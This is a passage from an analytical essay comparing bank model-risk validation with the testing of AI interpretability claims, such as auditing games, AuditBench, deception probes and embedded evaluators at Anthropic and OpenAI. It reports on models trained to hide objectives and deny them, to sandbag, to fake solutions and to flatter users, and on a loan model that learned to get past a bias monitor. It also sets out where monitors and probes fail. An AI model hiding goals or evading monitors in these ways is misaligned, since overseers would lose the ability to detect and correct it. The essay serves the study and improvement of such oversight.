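The American Bankers Association welcomed SR 26-2 as making room for responsible innovation, although it had opposed changing SR 11-7's text five years earlier. The case for matching oversight to a model's importance is strong. Small banks had been repeating validations of simple models every year, and some compliance teams had put off useful changes to their monitoring because of the paperwork. The new guidance lets them spend that time on more important models.

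Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners have some tools to make sure AI systems operate safely, though he acknowledges that federal guidance stopped short of setting rules. The main principles of SR 11-7 carry over fairly easily. An examiner can ask who tested an AI agent, whether the testers had a stake in the result and what the bank changed afterward, even if the agent doesn't meet the definition of a model.

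The first American Banker article agrees that SR 11-7 suited language models badly and that the agencies were right to stop applying it to them, but objects that they put nothing in its place. Several agents may work on one task, each using the previous agent's output. If each of five agents is right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, all five will be right only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). Under SR 26-2, banks should consider how models depend on one another, but this doesn't apply to agents, where the problem may be worse.

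In September, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop the new limits on supervisory criticism, warning that the limits could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

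The critics make a stronger case against the limits on examiners than against the text of SR 26-2, most of which is reasonable. The higher threshold for issuing a finding gives a hesitant examiner another reason to wait. But removing the limits would not make examiners act. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had more discretion than examiners have now, and they still took about two years to turn their concerns about its interest rate risk into a finding.

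## 2025 to 2026: Outside tests of interpretability claims at AI developers

SR 26-2 leaves each bank to decide how to check generative AI, and bank guidance never covered the companies that build it. Researchers, many of whom work for the developers, have tested some interpretability claims anyway. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies.

### A planted objective and four teams

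A bank can test its validators by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether they find it. AI researchers run a similar test called an auditing game, in which one group trains a hidden behavior into a model and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. The result is clear because the first group knows the right answer, which is rarely available for questions about what goes on inside an AI model.

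*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an early game of this kind, run by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, even when users would dislike the result. They did this using documents about invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They also trained the model not to reveal its objective.

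Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams received the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. All three found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, prompts meant to provoke odd behavior, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

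This was partly a success for interpretability, but the three winning teams could also read the documents that had taught the model its objective. A dangerous objective that arose by accident might leave no such documents. The fourth team had the least access, but its failure is only weak evidence that access mattered. If one of the four teams was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be that team.

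A later game supports the same conclusion, though. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that, without access to the models' internals, investigators in this 2025 game could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

Games played by human teams are hard to repeat, because investigators who have learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and gave each copy one of 14 behaviors. These include flattering every user, subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems.

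They trained each behavior in two ways, once with sample conversations that showed it and once with invented documents that described it. They then used two methods, one more effective than the other, to train the models not to confess. With 14 behaviors, this gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The investigator was Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. Another language model counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran each combination of tool and model 16 times, so each overall success rate below is based on 896 runs.

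| Extra tool | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the model | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | The model continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | The model writes the next message as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | The agent chooses the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
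| The same tools without a helper | The agent has to write every prompt itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri | The agent reads transcripts from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool alters the model's activations to make its answers more honest | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts. None of the three best tools examines the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders do, but they gave little benefit on any type of model.

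They did help in one case. Some of the models are skeptical of AI regulation, but only when a user brings up specific laws. On one of these models, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government. But two of the tools that don't look inside the model each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. This model was one of 12 on which Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools, so the result may overstate how well the sparse autoencoder would do on a model not used for tuning.

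Sometimes a tool produced the right evidence but the agent failed to use it. For the model that fakes programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior. Honesty steering hindered the agent, because the altered models often produced false confessions of faults, which the agent then investigated.

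The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. On models trained with documents and the weaker method of preventing confessions, the five tools that use a model's internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger method, the agent did worse with these tools than with chat alone, by 3.5 points on models trained with documents and 3.8 points on models trained with conversations. A developer that tested its tools only on the easier models would have concluded that they worked. LIME was misleading in much the same way in FinRegLab's tests on credit models.

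These success rates also limit how much a clean result can reassure anyone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden behavior of this kind. If an agent would find it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a search that finds nothing leaves a chance of

(0.10 × 0.42) ÷ (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) = 4.5%

On the hardest models, which were trained with conversations and the stronger method, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. At that rate, a search that finds nothing only reduces the chance that there is something to find from 10% to about 8%.

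False alarms would make a search even less useful, but the benchmark can't measure them because every model in it has a planted behavior. The agent also isn't penalized when nine out of ten guesses are wrong. If a bank's validators were wrong that often, developers would soon ignore them.

The results come mainly from one base model and a fairly small investigator agent, and a more capable agent might make better use of the same tools. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviors instilled by this kind of narrow training may leave clearer traces than those that emerge during ordinary training. Real hidden behaviors could therefore be harder to find.

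### Features from networks that had learned nothing

A sparse autoencoder gives researchers a long list of features, and they need a way to tell whether the features mean anything. In one common automatic method, a language model reads texts that activate a feature, writes a label for it, and uses the label to predict which other texts will activate it. If the predictions are accurate, the feature gets a high interpretability score.

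Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied automated interpretability metrics to language models with random weights, which have learned nothing from text and so have no concepts to find. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the metrics did not separate these models from trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A likely reason is that even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a sparse autoencoder can find a feature that responds to the word "Paris" although the network does nothing useful with it.

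The features of trained networks may still be real, but a high score isn't evidence that they are, because a test is informative only if a worthless model would probably fail it. FinRegLab's researchers applied the same principle when they compared explanation tools against four randomly chosen inputs.

Sparse autoencoders also do badly on one of the oldest checks in banking, which is to have a second person rebuild a model from scratch. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that changing only the random numbers from which training starts produces a different set of features. Both sets may be useful descriptions of the model, but a developer can't present either as the list of concepts the model uses.

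A follow-up paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), fixed parts of the sparse autoencoder, rather than the network, at random values and found that it still came close to fully trained ones on standard tests. This makes it harder to blame the earlier result on a peculiarity of random networks.

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help to detect harmful requests. They compared classifiers built on the autoencoders' features with simple probes trained directly on the model's activations. The probes did better, particularly on types of requests that weren't in the training data, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority afterward.

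This is close to what bank regulators call benchmarking, and the simpler method, probes, did better. But the comparison favors probes in one respect, because they need labeled examples and so researchers must already know what to look for. Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reasonably reply that the tool is meant for finding what nobody thought of, as in the 2025 auditing game. The AuditBench results are therefore stronger evidence against sparse autoencoders, since the agent there didn't know what to look for and they still helped very little.

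Other interpretability methods have done better. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after extra training. It identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that only asked questions. This can help developers learn what a round of training changed. The advantage is in dispute, however, because Kempf and colleagues report in *Simple LLM baselines are competitive for model diffing* (2026) that simpler methods can compete at comparing two models.

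So far, the tests give little support to claims that a model is safe because an interpretability tool found nothing. They give more support to using these tools to find possible problems, which people then confirm or reject by other means. The unfavorable results deserve some extra trust because several came from companies that had invested in the tools.

### Resident evaluators at Anthropic

Anyone with enough computing power can repeat a published experiment on an open model, but outsiders can't check an interpretability claim about an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access.

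In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. He cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, in a passage quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started work. The company compared the team to the resident examiners at large banks.

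Six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

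Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself if its employees who deal with Anthropic had to meet the legal independence standards for financial auditors.

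The point about authority is the strongest. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and they can demand that it fix a weakness, whereas METR can only publish its findings. The number of examiners matters less, because the OCC had 65 at JPMorgan in 2012 and they still didn't question the new VaR model. Bank examiners' findings are confidential, so METR has one power they lack, which is that customers, investors and legislators can read what it finds.

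That power depends on how much evidence METR can publish. From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

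In its public report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

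Only someone who had read both versions could notice the difference in wording, so access helped. But readers had to trust METR on most of the rest, and METR acknowledged that they were relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". One of Anthropic's co-founders replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The narrower redaction terms announced in October may let METR publish more, though a finding about a model's internals could easily reveal how the company built it.

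### What METR accepted and what it doubted

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's safety arguments before its staff moved in. In March 2026 it reviewed the company's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotage (METR 2026). It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was about the sensitivity of the company's tests, meaning whether they would have detected a real problem. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, and METR knew of some minor misbehavior that the tests had missed. METR was more confident that the risk was very low because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

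That last piece of evidence is a form of outcomes analysis and shares its usual weakness. A few weeks without a catastrophe provide little evidence about the risk of an event that might happen once in several years.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a longer argument. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, has eight main claims. Three of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behavior generally is very unlikely.

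Anthropic cites four kinds of evidence for the claim about unnoticed misalignment: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a study of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment of the finished models. Interpretability findings would be relevant mainly to the alignment assessment. None of the eight main claims is about what the models represent or compute.

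Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

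Interpretability may therefore have played only a small part in METR's conclusion. If a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, reviewers can rule one out without knowing whether the model is misaligned. Similarly, a bank can limit the damage from an unvalidated model by using it only for a few small loans, even if the model is bad. But the bank chooses that limit and can keep it in place, whereas AI capabilities rise with each new model. As a result, the main reason for METR's agreement gets weaker over time, and the evidence about misalignment would have to improve to take its place.

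METR worked under weaker terms in this review than its resident team has now. Jurkovic and colleagues call the review relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions. METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

Even so, examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the public report would have been too optimistic about that monitoring. JPMorgan's investors were in the same position in April 2012, when the bank published a VaR figure without saying that the model had changed.

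Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can properly audit such claims yet. Companies don't state them in a standard form that an outsider could check. Bank validators agree on what a default is, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them.

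In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the evaluator Apollo Research suggests that developers first make specific claims about safety, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. It also warns that this work may achieve little unless the findings affect the company's decisions, a condition SR 11-7 called "influence."

### OpenAI's terms

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor has a narrower task than METR's team at Anthropic.

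| Assessor | What it examines | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | The public, through two reports |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; possibly also its monitoring systems | The public |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behavior such as deception | OpenAI and the public |
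| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | OpenAI's researchers |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.)

Some of the assignments are short. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Six weeks may be enough to review a set of tests, but a team that then leaves can't check whether the company fixed the problems the team found, whereas bank examiners come back to do so.

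Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication.

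The rule about conversations is more restrictive. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo Research something important, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether the public hears about a problem that only its employees can describe. At JPMorgan, the VaR model's designer told Senate investigators about feeling rushed, which test results would not have shown.

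Goodfire's role matters most for interpretability claims. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will use its own software to study OpenAI's models, partly to help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down.

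Under SR 11-7, people who helped build a model could do validation work on it only if an independent party critically reviewed that work. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but if its tools help shape a model during training, someone else should check any later claim that those tools found nothing wrong with it. Apollo Research's inquiry into whether subversive reasoning would be detectable comes closer to such a check, although it covers more than interpretability.

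### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend partly on people inside the company who are willing to disagree with it. On 9 October 2026, five weeks before it announced the four agreements, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dispute.

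OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

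Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Companies have legitimate secrets, and safety researchers can mishandle them. But whichever account is right, if employees who watched this happen think they could be fired for talking to an evaluator, some will say less, and evaluators won't know what they missed.

Bank validators face similar pressure, but an examiner can ask to see their reports without the bank's approval. OpenAI's assessors have no such right unless their agreements grant it. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the terms of the new assessments unacceptable.

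### A yearly audit from 2028

So far, developers have chosen their evaluators and can end the arrangements. Illinois will take away part of that choice in 2028, when it begins requiring yearly independent audits of large developers of advanced AI. The state adopted the requirement in July 2026 through SB 315, the first law of its kind in the US (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

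Auditors are in a stronger position when the law requires an audit than when a developer invites one, but they still need a way to test interpretability claims. An auditor can establish in an afternoon that a developer ran its deception probe before every release. Finding out whether the probe detects deception requires something like an auditing game, in which someone plants behaviors in a model and counts how many the probe misses. If the audit only has to cover whether the developer followed its own procedures, auditors will probably settle for the easier check, as often happened at banks. A year is also a long time between audits for a developer that releases several models a year.

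In September Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture said they each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation from inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that nobody has settled how to fund the evaluators.

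## Which features of bank validation could carry over to interpretability claims

SR 11-7 offers a starting point for testing interpretability claims. A deception probe meets the guidance's definition of a model, so someone has to validate the probe separately from the AI model it describes, because whether the AI model is safe doesn't determine whether the probe works.

SR 11-7 told banks to validate a model's input, processing and reporting components. A probe's input is the activations and the labeled examples its builders trained it on. Its processing component is the weights and the threshold for raising an alarm. Its reporting component is the alarm, or the statement in a safety report that there were no alarms. A sparse autoencoder has the same components. Its processing component estimates how strongly each feature is active, and its reporting component is the feature's label, which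 can be wrong even when the estimate is right.

An error in any component can spoil the claim. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute repeated earlier work on a deception probe and found a discrepancy in the code that set its threshold. In the original result, the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With the threshold corrected, it caught 73.2%. As with JPMorgan's spreadsheet, the fault was in the implementation, and in this case people who had not built the probe found it by redoing the work.

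### What others have borrowed from banking

Bank staff have already applied SR 11-7 to generative AI. In *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025), Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues at Wells Fargo, who are giving their own views, describe how a bank's validators could test a language model that summarizes customers' calls or helps to draft credit memos. They keep conceptual soundness and outcomes analysis, and add checks for false statements and offensive language. Since vendors reveal little about how they built a model, validators assess its conceptual soundness partly by reviewing the published research on it. The plan is sensible for a bank that uses someone else's model for one task, but it mostly tests whether the model's output is good enough for that task. A developer making an interpretability claim has to show what happens inside the model.

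Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, compare bank practice with the testing of AI agents feature by feature in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper that gives only their own views. They conclude that the model inventory and the review of conceptual soundness carry over, as do the "three lines of defence", in which some staff build and run a model, others control its risk, and auditors check both groups. They think effective challenge and monitoring carry over only in part, because attackers adapt and an AI model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

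Nagaraj and Lee find no counterpart in AI to bank capital. A bank can absorb the losses from a bad model with money it has set aside, but no reserve can undo the theft of a data set. They argue that a developer has to make actions that would cause irreversible harm impossible in advance. A probe can only detect a problem, so even an accurate one is not enough if the AI model can do irreversible damage before anyone responds to an alarm.

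Other researchers have looked at risk management more broadly. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain why methods from nuclear power and aerospace fit AI badly. Engineers in those industries can usually specify in advance how a system might fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system in open-ended use. After a workshop with 22 experts, the researchers call for independent evaluation and "tiered disclosure", presumably so that evaluators can see more than the public. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that the safety practices emerging at AI developers often depart from established risk management. They list unsolved problems and deliberately propose no solutions.

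### The features compared

The table extends the comparison to interpretability claims. Its judgments are inferences from how SR 11-7 worked at banks and from recent tests of AI models, and do not come from any of these papers.

| Feature of bank validation | Counterpart for an interpretability claim | What it relied on in banking | Do AI developers meet that condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent validation | People who did not build the probe test it on the AI model | Access to the model and no stake in its passing | Partly; a few outside teams have access, on terms the developer agrees to |
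| Effective challenge | Critics can get a claim withdrawn or a release restricted | Incentives, competence and influence, with examiners to back them up | Mostly not; outsiders can publish but cannot demand a fix |
| Conceptual soundness | Evidence that the probe responds to deception and not to something that accompanies it | Established theory and inputs that people could interpret | Partly; researchers can run experiments but have no settled theory |
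| Benchmarking | Comparison with simpler methods and with a random network | A credible alternative model or data source | Yes |
| Outcomes analysis | Comparison of the probe's scores with confirmed cases of deception | Frequent outcomes that everyone could agree on | No, except for planted cases |
| Limits on use | A written limit on how far a release may depend on the probe | Staff with authority to enforce the limit, and capital to absorb mistakes | Partly; a developer can set a limit, but can also lift it |
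| Grading by materiality | More testing for claims that a release depends on | A measure of what was at stake, such as the value of loans | Partly; the importance of a claim is clear, but the possible harm is hard to measure |
| Inventory | A list of claims, with the model version, evidence and limits of each | A definition of what to list, and someone responsible for the list | Yes, if the developer assigns the job |

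Benchmarking and the inventory carry over most easily because neither requires outcomes data or a regulator. An inventory would also show when several claims depend on the same probe. Suppose a developer says that its model does not deceive users, hide its abilities or sabotage code, and all three claims rely on one probe. A single fault in the probe would undermine all three, even though they look like separate pieces of evidence. SR 11-7 also suggested recording how long each model was expected to remain valid. A probe might remain valid only until the next round of training, which can change the activations it reads.

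A validator can grade a claim's materiality by asking whether the developer would still release the model if the claim were false. If so, the claim needs little testing. None of the eight main claims about misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concerned what its models compute internally, so a validator of that report could reasonably have spent most of their time on evidence other than interpretability findings. A developer that wants to rely more on an interpretability finding should expect validators to scrutinize it more.

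### Validating a deception probe

In the earlier example, a developer's probe found no deception in a new model. No published standard describes how a validator should check such a claim. The procedure below is inferred by applying SR 11-7's elements to the probe, and it uses tests that researchers have already run separately.

The validator needs a statement of what the probe is for, and "detecting deception" is too vague. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) distinguishes instinctive deception, such as an opossum playing dead, from strategic deception, such as a poker player bluffing to influence what an opponent believes. The paper is mainly concerned with AI models that deceive strategically, but the two kinds can be hard to tell apart.

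Smith and colleagues describe a language model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. The model summarized each application, and another copy of it made the decision from the summary. Training rewarded decisions that favored certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavored groups more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal the bias, or it may just have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a detector of strategic deception should flag this behavior. The developer should put in writing before the test whether such cases count as strategic deception. Otherwise, it can decide afterward that the ones its probe missed did not count.

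A narrow purpose may also lead to a better probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that choosing the best single probe for every type of deception raised the AUC by only 0.032, while matching probes to types of deception in hindsight raised it by 0.108. A usable statement of purpose might be that the probe detects when this model gives evaluators a false account of its own actions although it has the correct information. The statement should also set maximum rates for misses and false alarms, just as banks were expected to set accuracy targets under SR 11-7.

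Next, the validator looks for other explanations of the probe's scores. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two existing deception probes on honest text that resembled deception. The examples included sarcasm, a game in which the model had to give wrong answers, role-play as a medieval peasant, and translations of a liar's words. The probes often raised false alarms, which suggests that they respond partly to the style or subject of the text. A validator should include many such cases, because a test that compares obvious lies with plain facts won't reveal this fault.

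The label on a test case can be wrong too. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini model that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the identity. They think the instruction may have changed what Gemini believed. If so, its false answers were not lies, and a probe that did not flag them as lies would be correct.

If the developer says it has found the mechanism behind deception, the validator should ask for an experiment that changes the mechanism. In work that Gupta and colleagues cite, researchers removed one direction from several models' activations, and the models stopped refusing harmful requests while their general abilities stayed about the same. A probe that only correlates with deception gives much weaker evidence about causes. It could still be a useful detector, because a feature can predict behavior without causing it. But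 Gupta and colleagues recommend causal evidence for safety arguments that have to hold under new conditions, as claims about a newly released model usually do.

Training the same kind of probe on a network with random weights takes little effort and can quickly expose a bad probe. If the second probe separates the honest examples from the deceptive ones almost as well, the examples probably differ in wording, and the original probe may be relying on that difference. The same kind of comparison works for sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, partly random versions scored only 3% to 8% lower than fully trained ones on a test that used five features at a time, so a good score on that test means little.

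The validator should also compare the probe with a simpler method, such as asking another language model to read the transcript. Cooney and colleagues did this with models they had trained to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5, the best probe scored 0.65, and the language model scored 0.82. But the language model could read the lying models' written reasoning, and the researchers had kept only cases in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief. A probe is most valuable when the written reasoning shows no sign of lying, so the validator should report those cases separately.

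The validator should next run a sensitivity analysis, rewording the prompts and changing the length of the answers, separately and together. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found that the design of the system prompt, a model's standing instructions, explained 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, far more than the training data or the layer of the network that the probe read. Many probes also average their scores over a whole answer, so one lie in a long and otherwise honest answer may barely change the average.

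A probe's alarm threshold needs its own test. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe that detects falsification by AI agents and has an AUC of 0.979, close to the maximum of 1. The probe caught 56.8% of cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%. Publishing only the AUC would make the probe look much better than it is in use.

Even the looser setting would create a lot of work for investigators. Suppose the probe checks 100,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive, and the same rates apply to single answers. It would catch about 57 of the deceptive answers and raise about 2,000 false alarms, so investigators would have to read about 36 flagged answers to find each deceptive one. If they had time to read only a few hundred, they would miss most of the deceptive answers the probe had caught.

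The most demanding test uses cases that outsiders have planted, because a developer's own examples are likely to resemble the ones it used for training. Cooney and colleagues show how much this can matter. They instructed 31 open models to lie about trivia, and separately trained 13 models to hide a belief or habit. For example, one model behaves as if the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about the user into French, it uses feminine word forms, which gives the researchers some evidence of the belief apart from the model's denial.

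The table compares how well three detectors worked on the trained models and on the original versions of those models, which the researchers simply told to lie.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, model told to lie | Balanced accuracy, model trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that reads the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

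With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector would catch 71% of lies at a balanced accuracy of 0.85, but only 5% at 0.52. A developer that had tested the first detector only on models told to lie would have seen good results, even though the detector offered almost no protection against models trained to lie.

Two of the detectors also did badly when the researchers instructed, rather than trained, a model to keep the user's gender secret, so training was not the only cause of the drop. The "did you lie?" probe still did well on that task, so training seems to be what weakened it. A validator therefore needs to test detectors on different kinds of lies, produced in different ways.

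Better probes may already exist. *Telling FIBS* (2026), published four months later, reports that more complex probes, trained on a wider range of falsehoods, were highly effective in the setting Cooney and colleagues used. So the earlier results don't rule out effective deception probes. But a developer can rely on the later results only if it uses the same kind of probe and tests it on its own model.

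Finally, the validator records how much the release decision may depend on the probe. An alarm could be enough to delay the release while people investigate. The absence of an alarm could count as modest supporting evidence, but only for the model version and types of deception tested, and never as the sole reason for release. Cooney and colleagues similarly think that lie detectors could plausibly help as one of several auditing tools, but that current ones can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. On their evidence, a validator should let this developer use its probe to find suspicious cases, but should not accept a lack of alarms as proof that the model is honest.

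### How many planted cases are enough

If the probe catches all of 30 independent planted cases, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

so a perfect result still leaves room for a probe that misses almost one case in ten. The table gives the limit for larger tests too, along with the chance that a bad probe and a very good one would each pass with no misses.

| Planted cases, none missed | 95% upper limit on the miss rate | Chance of passing if the probe misses 5% | Chance of passing if the probe misses 0.1% |
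|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 21% | 97% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Less than 0.001% | 74% |

The last column shows that with 300 cases, a strict standard would fail about a quarter of very good probes because of a single unlucky miss. Bank supervisors had the same difficulty with VaR exceptions and created a yellow zone for doubtful results. A validator could respond to one miss by adding cases. With one miss, it takes about 473 cases in total to bring the upper limit down to 1%. This works only if the validator planned for the extra cases beforehand, because adding them only when a result is disappointing gives a bad probe extra chances to pass.

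The cases also have to be independent. A developer can easily produce 300 cases by rewording 30 scenarios ten times each. If the probe always catches or misses all ten versions together, the test provides only as much evidence as 30 independent cases and the upper limit is still 9.5%, so validators should count scenarios rather than transcripts.

Keeping the cases secret until the test matters for a similar reason. Suppose a developer builds 20 probes, each of which misses 10% of cases, and tries them all on the same 30 cases. If their misses are independent, the chance that at least one probe gets a perfect score is

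1 − (1 − 0.9³⁰)²⁰ ≈ 58%

The developer could then present that probe as the one that passed. Outsiders can prevent this by testing only the final probe, on cases the developer has never seen.

### Where the comparison with banks is weak

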